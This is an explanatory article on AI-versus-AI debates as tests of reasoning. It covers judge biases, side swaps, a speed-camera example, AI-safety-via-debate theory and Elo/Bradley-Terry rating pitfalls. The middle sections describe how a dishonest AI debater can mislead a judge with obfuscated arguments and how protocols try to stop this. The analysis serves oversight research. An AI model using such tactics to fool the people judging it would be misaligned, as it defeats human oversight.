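# Debates between AI systems as a test of reasoning: what the results can and cannot show

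## What a debate between AI systems is, and what its verdict could show

A debate between AI systems is an exchange in which two systems defend opposing positions and a neutral judge decides between them. The systems are nearly always large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a request. Some researchers stage debates to supervise AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces this use to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, in which a human or a weaker model judges an argument between two equally capable systems. Other researchers want to measure the debaters themselves. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) built a public arena for that purpose, and its announcement, *Letting Large Models Debate* (Hugging Face, 2024), called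 debate "an excellent way to showcase reasoning strength and language abilities". A verdict alone does not show which of these two abilities earned it.

### One debate from start to finish

Every debate needs a motion, a statement that one side defends and the other attacks. The organiser assigns the sides, usually without regard to what either system would answer if asked directly. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) describes a typical procedure. The topics are open questions with two sides, such as whether alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels. Each model has standing instructions to support its side with logic, facts and evidence, and to be convincing, factual and concise. One model opens, and the other attacks its arguments and presents its own evidence. They alternate for four rounds, each seeing the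 whole exchange so far, and the model that spoke second also speaks last. The transcript then goes to an LLM judge, a language model instructed to weigh clarity, factuality and use of evidence, rebuttal, logical consistency, persuasiveness, conciseness and coherence. The judge scores both debaters and names a winner.

Moniri and colleagues run each topic twice, swapping the models' positions the second time, because one side of a question may be easier to argue and a judge may favour whoever speaks first or last. This precaution is known as a side swap. A model wins the topic only if it wins both debates.

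Debate formats vary considerably. Carro and colleagues have both sides write at the same time, so that neither gets the last word. Each side gets three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge is sometimes a person. They also run a comparison condition called consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer unopposed.

Debate before a judge is easy to confuse with "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a problem and revise their replies to reach a better joint answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes the two. Some versions of multi-agent debate do include opposition. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) separates collaborative methods, which seek consensus, from adversarial ones, which are meant to prevent groupthink, but it still tests whether the group decides more reliably. According to *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across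 Languages?* (2026), most work on LLM debate treats the exchange as a route to a better final answer, score or verdict. A headline that debate improves reasoning will therefore often be about a group's joint answer, which doesn't show which model reasons best.

The other procedure is to rate separate replies. On Chatbot Arena, a popular website for comparing models, users choose between two models' responses to the same request, and neither model sees the other's response. The BAAI team considers this a defect because it leaves the limits of a model's reasoning untested. They have a point, because a debater has to deal with objections it did not choose, from an opponent with an incentive to find weak spots. This is the best reason to expect a debate to reveal something about reasoning that a single polished reply would not.

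### Reasoning well, persuading and being right

Reasoning quality is how well conclusions follow from their premises and fit the evidence, including how well the reasoner finds and answers objections. Persuasiveness is how often or how far a debater moves a judge or audience toward its side. Fluency is how smooth, polished, full and confident the wording is, regardless of the argument's merit.

Logic has two stricter terms, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Truth is a property of single statements. The encyclopedia gives an example of a valid argument with a false conclusion, which is that all toasters are time-travel devices because all toasters are made of gold and everything made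 of gold is a time-travel device. This argument is unsound because its premises are false. Another example is invalid but has a true conclusion, which is that John Paul II was a pope because every pope lives at the Vatican and he lived there. The conclusion doesn't follow, since other people live there too.

The other terms name qualities that can just as easily occur separately. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home because a reliable forecast predicted a dry day has reasoned well, even if it rains. A correct proof persuades nobody if nobody in the room can follow it. A fluent sales talk can fail to persuade because it is so smooth that the customer walks out.

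Few arguments in a real debate are deductive. Most can be defeated by further information. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, describe a looser standard for such arguments called cogency, which requires premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient for drawing it. They distinguish cogency from rhetorical effectiveness, which is success in persuading an audience, and from dialectical reasonableness, which is whether the argument helps to resolve the dispute and has met the objections to it. They also raise the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's question of whether a "strong" argument is one that persuades the audience or one that ought to. A judge asked which debater had the stronger case can answer in either sense without noticing the ambiguity.

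### The inference from winning to reasoning

When someone takes the winner of a debate for the better reasoner, the thought runs through four steps:

1. The system won.
2. So the judge found its case stronger.
3. So its case was stronger.
4. So the system reasons better.

Each line can be true while the next is false, and even the first can mislead, because a win may reflect the opponent's trouble with the format rather than the winner's skill. In early trials on the BAAI platform, one model wrote speeches for both sides at once, and others agreed with their opponents when they should have opposed them.

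A judge's vote can depend on things other than the arguments. The judge may favour a speaking position or the side it believed before the debate began, and experimenters have measured several such biases. Even a fair judge may be following a rule about who wins when neither case succeeds. A vote decided by that rule does not mean that the judge found the winner's case convincing.

Even a sincere verdict shows which case was stronger only as far as the judge can check the claims. Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that if the judge is too weak to assess facts, the winner is the model better at convincing the judge that it is factual. When they had their judge, GPT-4, state the main reason for its choices, clarity and coherence were the most decisive. They do not regard this as fatal, because they think people look for persuasiveness in a chatbot and they set out to measure general conversational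 ability. That aim is defensible, but it is different from measuring reasoning. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines how different the two are. Crowdworkers ranked all nine LLM configurations above all 13 human debaters for persuasiveness, but under formal rules of argument the LLMs did substantially worse and the humans remained competitive.

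The last step, from the strength of a case to the reasoning of the system that made it, is unreliable. A case may be strong because of the assigned side, a weak opponent, or documents that only one system could look up. It may also come from memory. Stock arguments about nuclear power or the death penalty exist in thousands of copies, and a model can reproduce a good one without working anything out. Swapping sides corrects for an easy side but not for memory, because a model with a large stock of ready arguments will have them for both sides. The verdict can also underrate a system's reasoning, because a system that admits its assigned position is wrong loses the debate, even though admitting it would often be the better reasoning.

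### A constructed example: the speed cameras

Consider an invented, deliberately simple debate on the motion "The new speed cameras reduced accidents." A town put cameras at the ten junctions that had the worst accident record last year, and accidents there fell by 20%. The system defending the motion fluently cites studies from several other towns, describes a crossing where a child was nearly killed and where parents now feel safe, explains how cameras slow drivers down, and ends with a confident summary. The opposing system tersely argues that junctions picked for a bad year tend to improve even without cameras, and repeats this one point when pressed.

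The point is a good one, because accident counts vary by chance. The ten worst junctions in any year will include some that are dangerous and some that were merely unlucky, and the unlucky ones will probably have fewer accidents the next year. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Newcastle University (2017) explains it for real camera sites, where collisions tend to fall after a short-term rise even if nothing is done to the site.

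To illustrate the objection, suppose the ten junctions had 200 accidents last year and 160 this year. If their long-run average is 160, the town should have expected 160 without cameras, and the fall is no evidence that the cameras worked. If the average is 180, chance accounts for 20 of the 40 fewer accidents, and the cameras may have prevented the other 20, about 11% of those expected. If the average is 150, the junctions did slightly worse than expected. The fall is 20% in all three cases, so that figure cannot by itself support the motion. Suppose also that the fluent system's studies are before-and-after counts at sites chosen for their bad records. The objection then applies to those studies too, although the terse system doesn't point this out. Studies that used similar junctions without cameras for comparison would have answered the objection.

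The objection does not prove the motion false. Critics were right that the naive argument for speed cameras was bad, but research on real cameras suggests that they work. *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008) reports that University of Liverpool researchers found a 50% fall in accidents before allowing for regression to the mean and a 19% fall after. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2019) used a different method that also corrects for how authorities choose the sites, and estimated an average reduction of 15% in England.

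Which system should win depends on the burden of proof, the duty to give sufficient reason for a position. Competitive debaters commonly place it on the side that supports the motion, so the opposition wins if the arguments are equally strong. Under that convention the terse system wins, because the other side did not establish its claim. A judge who asks which position is more probable may reasonably vote the other way, since drivers do tend to slow down for cameras and the terse system offered no evidence that these cameras had failed. If the terse system has to show that the cameras made no difference, it loses. The transcript is the same in all three cases. Criteria such as clarity, evidence and rebuttal don't settle which of the three questions the judge should answer, but the wording of the motion might. If the motion had been "The fall of 20% shows that the cameras reduced accidents",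 the terse system's one objection would have refuted it.

### Ways of scoring the exchange

The organiser decides which side bears the burden of proof, often without announcing it, and also chooses the scoring method. Either choice can change the winner of the camera debate.

| Method | What settles the result | Probable winner |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | The judge's single decision on who did better | Fluent system, unless the judge knows about regression to the mean |
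| Rubric | Marks for listed qualities, added up | Fluent system, narrowly |
| Change in audience opinion | Votes before and after the debate | Fluent system if the audience starts undecided; perhaps the terse one if it starts convinced |
| Rule about unanswered arguments | What each side left standing | Either, depending on whether the judge counts arguments or weighs them |
| Formal rules | Permitted moves and fixed conditions of defeat | Terse system, or a draw |
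| Known answer | An answer established independently of the debate | Whichever side is true |

Organisers can combine an overall verdict with a rubric. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues had five raters read each debate between a language model and an experienced human debater, and collected a win-or-loss judgment and scores from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions. A rubric makes the judge's standards visible, but somebody still has to choose them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses a rubric with six headings, each worth up to five points: written clarity, organization, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. The rubric is used to check that both sides debated well enough, not to pick a winner, and the pass mark is 27 points out of 30.

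If the rubric were used to pick one of the cameras, the fluent system might get 5 for clarity, 5 for organization, 4 for evidence, 3 for argumentation, 2 for responsiveness and 5 for conduct, for a total of 24. The terse system might get 3.5, 3, 2, 5, 5 and 5 on the same criteria, for a total of 23.5. These marks are invented but not unfair, and the terse system loses despite leading by five points on argumentation and responsiveness combined. Half the available points go to clarity, organization and conduct, none of which depends on whether the conclusion follows. Human contests also reward such qualities by design. Judges at the World Schools Debating Championships give style 40% of the mark, as much as content.

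When a debate is scored by how many people change their minds, the result also depends on what the audience believed beforehand. *An AI vs AI debate tool to surface strong arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a tool whose users vote on a proposition, read a case for each side, vote again, and only then learn which model argued which side. If 80 of 100 readers already believe in the cameras, the fluent system can win over at most 20, while the terse one can win over up to 80. The same two speeches could therefore get a different result in another town.

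A rule about unanswered arguments counts against both systems. The terse system's single objection never receives an answer, but the terse system also fails to address the crossing, the parents or any of the studies by name. Wachsmuth and colleagues report a scholarly version of the rule, "dialectical satisfactoriness", which is met when the debaters have sufficiently answered all questions and objections. A judge who only counts will find one unanswered argument on one side and perhaps six on the other. To see that the one matters more than the six, the judge must work out which omission was fatal, and that takes the reasoning skill the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

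Formal rules are meant to keep the judge's taste from deciding who wins. In Robinson and colleagues' system, a debater loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing its own, and a debate that runs past a set limit is a draw. These rules don't reward eloquence directly, but it may still help a debater keep talking long enough to draw.

Scoring by a known answer keeps taste out of the result, but it only works for questions that somebody has already settled. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) turns examination questions into debates. One model defends the official answer, another defends an alternative, and the judge does not know which is which. In the camera example, if a later comparison with similar junctions found a real reduction of 10%, the fluent system would have been right, but a judge who voted for it would have picked the known answer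 because of an argument that did not support it.

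## Theory: when the better argument wins

Most of the theory of debate concerns questions with no known answer against which to score the result. The judge could not find the answer alone and hopes the debate will reveal it. Theorists ask which rules, and what kind of debaters, would make the correct side win.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner, for instance the system that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Its usefulness depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given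 setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening early might have chosen wrongly, but each side had a reason to mention what the other left out. The debate follows this single line of argument and never covers the beaches or the weather. A system that switches to Hawaii loses, because it has abandoned its first answer. If both sides play well, this one line is evidence about all the lines they could have taken.

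Two rules distinguish this game from most competitive debating. Neither side has to defend an assigned position, so both may give the same answer. A debater also needs to refute only one of its opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Under the second rule, the terse system in the speed-camera debate may ignore the child at the crossing. This rule suits a chain of reasoning better than a collection of weak evidence, where losing one item changes little. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated its confidence. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

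### Checking one step of a very long argument

Debate appeals to theorists mainly because a judge can settle a question without examining everything that bears on it. Irving and colleagues show this with the counting of prime numbers. In a small version, there are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the first debater, usually called Alice, claims that there are seven, and Bob disputes it. The rules require Alice to split her claim, so she says that four of the primes lie between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. The judge checks that four and three make seven. One of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob disputes the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again disputes the second count. She splits that into one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16, and Bob disputes the count for 15 to 16. Alice now has to say which of those two numbers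 is prime. She names 15, the judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

That took four splits. A range of about a million numbers takes 20, and a range too large for any computer to search takes a few hundred. The judge does some addition and tests one number.

Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about debate in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge working alone can settle only questions that a fairly quick computation can answer. A judge who receives one proposed solution can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check. A judge who hears a debate with optimal play can settle every question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could answer with a manageable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time. One example is who would win a length-limited game of Go if both players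 played perfectly.

Optimal play is a strong assumption: each side always makes the move that does best against the best replies. In the example with primes, Bob has to know at every split which half contains the false number. If he picks the wrong half even once, everything Alice says from then on can be true, and she wins with a false total. The theorem avoids this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. It also replaces the human judge with a procedure that, unlike real judges, makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues worry particularly about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. They present the theorem as an analogy and say that whether debate works with people needs to be tested.

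Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) also assumed all-powerful debaters in *Debate is efficient with your time*, and calculated how little the judge would have to read. Suppose an answer depends on a computation with about a million elementary steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 23 binary digits, 20 to identify the step and three to check it. Doubling the length of the computation adds one digit.

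The 2018 paper also contains an experiment, now mainly of historical interest. Language models could not yet hold a serious debate, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the three pixels that each program revealed. When shown six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the six pixels came from a debate, the honest program won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest program did not have to commit to one false digit in advance.

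Both programs used the same search method and computing budget to choose their pixels. The honest one won eight pictures for every one it lost, so its advantage came from arguing the honest side. Irving and colleagues note that an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching them play one game. That inference works because the players start with roughly equal chances, but debaters do not when the question has a true answer.

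### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debaters with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this happened when people debated physics questions before human judges. Barnes and Christiano had found remedies for several dishonest tactics, including evasion and ambiguous wording, but none for "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments with a few false steps that neither debater can locate.

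Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can construct an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then supports that claim with further claims chosen the same way, and repeats the process. Eventually it is either defending a true claim or has gathered enough plausible false ones to support almost any conclusion.

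Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Fast tests show that it is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. A dishonest debater says that it has none, and divides this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They saw no such giveaway in the physics debates.

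The judge can't simply distrust arguments in which nobody can vouch for every step, because honest arguments can look the same. If an argument has 100 necessary steps and one is false, a step chosen at random will still be correct 99 times out of 100. In an honest argument of the same length, the judge might be only 99% sure of each step. If the doubts are independent, the judge should give the whole argument a 37% chance of being correct. These figures are invented, but the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped had around 30 steps when less than half finished, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about single steps to favour the honest side.

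Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they could not write out an argument that a layperson could check. Their confidence may depend on technical concepts or on having seen many similar cases. A system could likewise reach the right answer by good reasoning and have no argument that would win the debate, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats the winner as the better reasoner.

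### Rules that make a hidden flaw less useful

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Bob can go through the steps one by one, so he no longer has to guess where a flaw might be. An honest debater with limited computing power can therefore beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's work stays about the same however long the argument is.

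The method also extends to questions on which human judges differ. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would agree its method is clearly flawed. Bob objects, and a group of raters looks at that study alone. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate. This version also requires that small shifts in the raters' opinions cannot add up to a different conclusion. Even then, the theorem guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning each debate. A single win would therefore be weak evidence, but a majority over 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

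The method has two demanding requirements. The debaters must be able to predict human judgments accurately, and the complete argument must be short enough to write down. According to the online post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument that people could check may be impossibly long even when the AI system's own reasoning was short.

To avoid writing everything out, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob a different job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and her reward depends on the size of his error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to choose blindly, so she will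 probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error there is about one point, so she gains very little from a flaw that she cannot find herself.

An honest Alice wins under these rules if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot greatly change the probability of its conclusion. In July 2026 the team corrected its definition of stability, because an error in the original had undermined the main theorem of an earlier version. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one.

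Under the stability condition, a debater who gives a terse, strictly logical argument can lose even if every step is correct. A mathematical proof is usually unstable, because one false step ruins it. The protocol cannot distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones, so it rejects both. To win, the prover has to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might submit mathematical subclaims as proofs that a computer can check, and debate only the rest.

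*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same kind of question. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on them, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim by a weighted lottery, and the debate continues about that one.

In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice asserts that 66 support her. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are bad. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a random pick finds a bad one about a quarter of the time, and ten different picks find at least one about 96% of the time. If Alice instead asserts that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one bad paper is enough to leave her without a majority, and ten picks have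 a 20% chance of finding it. The rules let Bob reject that argument as too delicate.

Here the guarantee holds for every question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules could do substantially better on these arguments if the judge can only answer questions and nobody can look inside the judge's reasoning. With a one-in-four chance at each level and three levels of subclaims, a single debate guarantees only a one-in-64 chance of catching a false claim, so the organiser must run the debate many times. This still takes far less work than checking the nearly one million subclaims that three levels would produce if each claim split into 99.

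In the lottery, Bob can also win by following the best strategy without any idea which of Alice's statements is false, as long as he understands how her conclusion depends on them.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. The objection about equal ability applies more to the 2018 game than to the 2023 rules, which allow the honest side to be much weaker. The paper shows how to verify a single system's work by spot checks instead, provided that a few wrong intermediate answers would not change the result. The newer debate rules require similar stability. When an argument is that stable, a judge may not need an opponent to attack it.

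### Rivals who can withhold evidence but not forge it

Economists had asked decades earlier when a decision-maker needs competing parties to bring out the truth. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between people with something to gain reveals all the relevant facts. They assumed the facts are verifiable, so the parties can withhold them but cannot invent them.

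Suppose an inspector has scored a used van from 1 to 5, and the seller can show the report or withhold it. A wary buyer reasons that a seller with a 5 would show it, so silence means 4 or less. A seller with a 4 would then show it too, and so on down, until silence means a 1. The wary buyer therefore learns the score even without a competing seller. A naive buyer who takes silence to mean an average van will overpay for a 1 or a 2. If a rival dealer has a copy of the report and wants the sale, the rival will show the bad score, and even the naive buyer will learn the truth. But if both dealers sell vans with the same hidden defect, neither will mention it.

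These cases correspond to Milgrom and Roberts's main results. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what there is to find out and what the parties want may not need competition. Without that knowledge, competition is not generally enough. It helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as they are in a zero-sum debate. The assumption about evidence is harder to meet. A language model can make up a study, and the other side's honesty then protects the judge only if the judge can find out which study is real.

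Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask which debate rules give a listener with time for only a few arguments the best chance of reaching the right conclusion. Blanchenay (2010) sets out their example for a reading group in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*. Suppose the question is whether to build a bridge. There are five facts, each favouring one side, and the right answer is the side with at least three. All 32 combinations are equally likely. The debaters know all five facts and can prove any that favour them, but the listener will hear only two in total.

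If only the side in favour speaks, it can show two good facts whether it has three or only two. The listener can do better than believe it every time by putting facts 1 and 2 in one group and 3, 4 and 5 in another, and accepting the case only when both facts shown come from the same group. Any three facts include two from the same group, so a deserving case always succeeds. An undeserving case succeeds in four of the 32 combinations.

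Letting the opponent answer reduces the errors to three, if the listener fixes in advance which facts answer which. The side in favour states one fact and wins unless the opponent can prove a fact that answers it. For example, the rules might allow fact 1 to be answered only by fact 2, fact 2 by 3 or 5, fact 3 by 1 or 5, fact 4 by 3, and fact 5 by 4. Fact 3 then defeats an argument from fact 4 but not one from fact 1, although it is equally true in both debates. The three remaining errors occur when only facts 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5 favour the bridge. In these cases the opponent loses despite being right, knowing all the facts and making no mistakes. Even the best possible rules for such a short debate sometimes let the wrong side win.

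### Answers that people recognise when they see them

In a related study of group problem solving, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) asked when a member who has the right answer will persuade the others. They called the relevant property demonstrability and gave four conditions for it. The members must share a system of words or mathematics in which the answer counts as correct, and they must have enough information. Those without the answer must be able to recognise it when they see it, and the member who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to show it.

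On some problems, a group often needs only one correct member to reach the right answer, a pattern that psychologists call "truth wins". For example, many people struggle to find the word that goes with cottage, Swiss and cake, but hardly anyone disputes "cheese" once somebody says it. Many mathematical problems work the same way. The pattern depends on the problem as well as the people. When the same groups took a word test of this kind and a general test of mental ability, the pattern held on the word test, but on the general test a lone correct member faced strong pressure to conform.

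Eloquence hardly matters when an answer is demonstrable, because other people can check it. This explains why a terse debater might do well with one judge and badly with another. The speed-camera objection is demonstrable to a judge who can follow its arithmetic about a bad year, while other judges have only a brief statement to go on.

### What winning would then show

These results suggest that the winner will usually be right if the judge can correctly check the step that decides the dispute, and if the honest debater can find that step or get the other side penalized for hiding it. The evidence must also be hard to forge, and the rules must allow for fragile arguments and for bad luck in a single debate. Experiments with language models suggest similar conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helped only when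 it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. Most tournaments don't try to meet these conditions. Their judges read a few speeches on a broad motion and give an overall verdict.

Even if these conditions were met, debates would not rank systems by how well they reason. The theorems concern whether the judge reaches the right answer, and under the best rules a competent debater defending that answer beats any opponent, however brilliant. If two competent systems debated a motion with a definite answer under such rules and then swapped sides, each would win once, when it defended the right answer. Moniri and colleagues credit a system with a topic only if it wins from both sides, which here would mean winning once with the wrong answer. Its opponent may have missed a refutation that a better reasoner would have found, or the judge may have failed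 to follow the refutation. Only the first would be evidence about the debaters' reasoning, but the verdict would be the same in both cases.

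## Tournaments and ratings on open questions

A single verdict may depend on the motion, the judge or luck, so tournament organisers stage hundreds or thousands of debates and use the results to rate each system. Most of the motions are open questions, so nobody can look up which side was right. Repetition averages out luck, but it can't remove a preference that the judges bring to every debate, so a very precise rating may still measure the wrong quality.

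### From wins to ratings

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single positive number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

The rating model treats the ratio of two competitors' strengths as the odds that one beats the other, so a competitor of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. A program searches for the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Not every pair of competitors has to meet, because the model multiplies odds. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, A's odds against C should be 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance of winning.

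Leaderboards usually print these strengths on the scale of the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. With ratings R_A and R_B, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The reference article *Bradley–Terry model* points out that Elo ratings use the same model in different units. The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two ratings. A gap of 100 points gives the higher-rated system a 64% chance of winning, and a gap of 400 points gives it a 91% chance, or odds of ten to one.

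To turn a rating gap into a chance of winning, a reader has to know which scale the leaderboard uses. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes how Chatbot Arena fits its ratings by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The results are multiplied by 400 and increased by 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings. The paper calls this step purely cosmetic, and it does leave the predictions unchanged. But the paper's formula uses powers of e (about 2.718) where the chess formula uses powers of ten. Under the formula as written, a 400-point gap means odds of only 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of winning, compared with 10 to 1 in chess. Matching the chess scale would require multiplying by about 174 instead of 400.

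"Elo" also refers to a method of updating ratings after each contest. Kumar, Goekjian and Coates adapted it for human debaters, using the chess divisor of 400 and a multiplier of 32, which they admit is arbitrary. A win counts as 1, and the winner gains 32 times the difference between 1 and the result expected from the two ratings. A debater rated 200 points above an opponent gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing.

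With such updates, the order of the contests affects the ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and each beats the other once. If A wins first, the ratings move to 1,016 and 984. B's later win is a mild upset and earns slightly more than 16 points, so B finishes about three points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit to both results at once gives the two equal ratings. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the running version adapts when the competitors change but never settles on a final value. That may suit students who improve over a season, but fitting all the results together makes more sense for a fixed version of a language model.

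If a competitor has won every debate, the joint fit cannot give it a finite rating, because a higher rating would always fit better. Analysts often add a penalty that pulls extreme ratings towards the average. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, examined what happens when the organiser also uses earlier results to choose each new pairing, for instance to match close rivals. They found in simulated and real data that the most common penalty could then bias the ratings substantially. Two leaderboards built from similar debates can therefore show different gaps between competitors only because their analysts fitted the model differently.

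### Side swaps and draws

Swapping sides removes the advantage of an easier side only if the analyst uses both results. Moniri and colleagues counted a topic as a win for a model only if it won both debates. They also had each of their nine models debate a copy of itself, and the results show how large the advantage of a side can be.

Two equally strong copies of one model debated each topic twice, swapping seats between debates. If the judge had picked each winner at random, one copy would have won both debates on about half of the topics. In Moniri and colleagues' table, this happened on only about a tenth. On most of the other topics, apart from those where the judge called a debate a draw, each copy won once. Because the copies had swapped seats, this means the same seat won both times, so the seat nearly always decided the winner when the debaters were equally strong.

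The design can't show how much of an advantage came from the side a model defended and how much came from speaking order. The first speaker always defended the same side of the topic, so when the models swapped places, they swapped both. To separate the two effects, an organiser would need four debates per topic, with each model defending each side once as first speaker and once as second.

Instead of requiring two wins, an analyst can put the advantage into the model, much as sports statisticians do with home advantage. The log of A's odds is then

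(A's strength − B's strength) + advantage of A's seat

If judges just favour the last speaker, the organiser can use one estimate of that advantage for the whole tournament. If some motions favour the supporting side and others the opposing side, the organiser needs a separate estimate for each motion, and enough debates on each motion to make it.

Moniri and colleagues' stricter rule often produces draws. Across the 36 pairings of different models in their table, just over half of the topics had no winner. The standard formula does not account for draws. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of the Elo method on Chatbot Arena, where ties make up a notable share of users' verdicts.

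The choice of remedy can change a rating a great deal. Llama-2-7b beat Vicuna-13b on six topics, lost on two and drew on 17. An analyst who throws the draws away sees a 75% winning rate, which corresponds to a gap of 191 points. If each draw counts as half a win for both sides, the rate falls to 58% and the gap to 56 points. A better remedy, due to the statistician Roger Davidson, gives draws a term of their own:

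P(draw) = v√(ab) / (a + b + v√(ab))

Here v measures how prone the contest is to draws, and the chance that A wins is a divided by the same denominator. For these two models, the strengths stay at three to one and v is large, so the formula predicts that most topics will end in a draw and that Llama-2-7b will win most of the rest.

Frequent draws also make a tournament slower to reach a stable ranking. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) compared Bradley-Terry ratings with overall scores on simulated and real data. The overall scores generally gave more reliable rankings, though they could underrate a strong model that made rare but serious errors. Pairwise contests were good at identifying strong models with low overall scores, but needed more comparisons when draws were common.

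### One strength per competitor

The Bradley-Terry model represents each competitor's strength with a single number, so if A is favoured against B and B against C, A must be favoured against C. This may not hold for debating styles.

Suppose debater A cites a great many studies, B looks for one fatal error, and C makes only a few careful claims. B beats A, because so many studies are likely to include a bad one. A beats C, because the judge finds C's case thin. C beats B, because B finds no fatal error in C's claims. If each of these wins happens 70% of the time, the model's best fit gives all three debaters the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, even though every match has a clear favourite.

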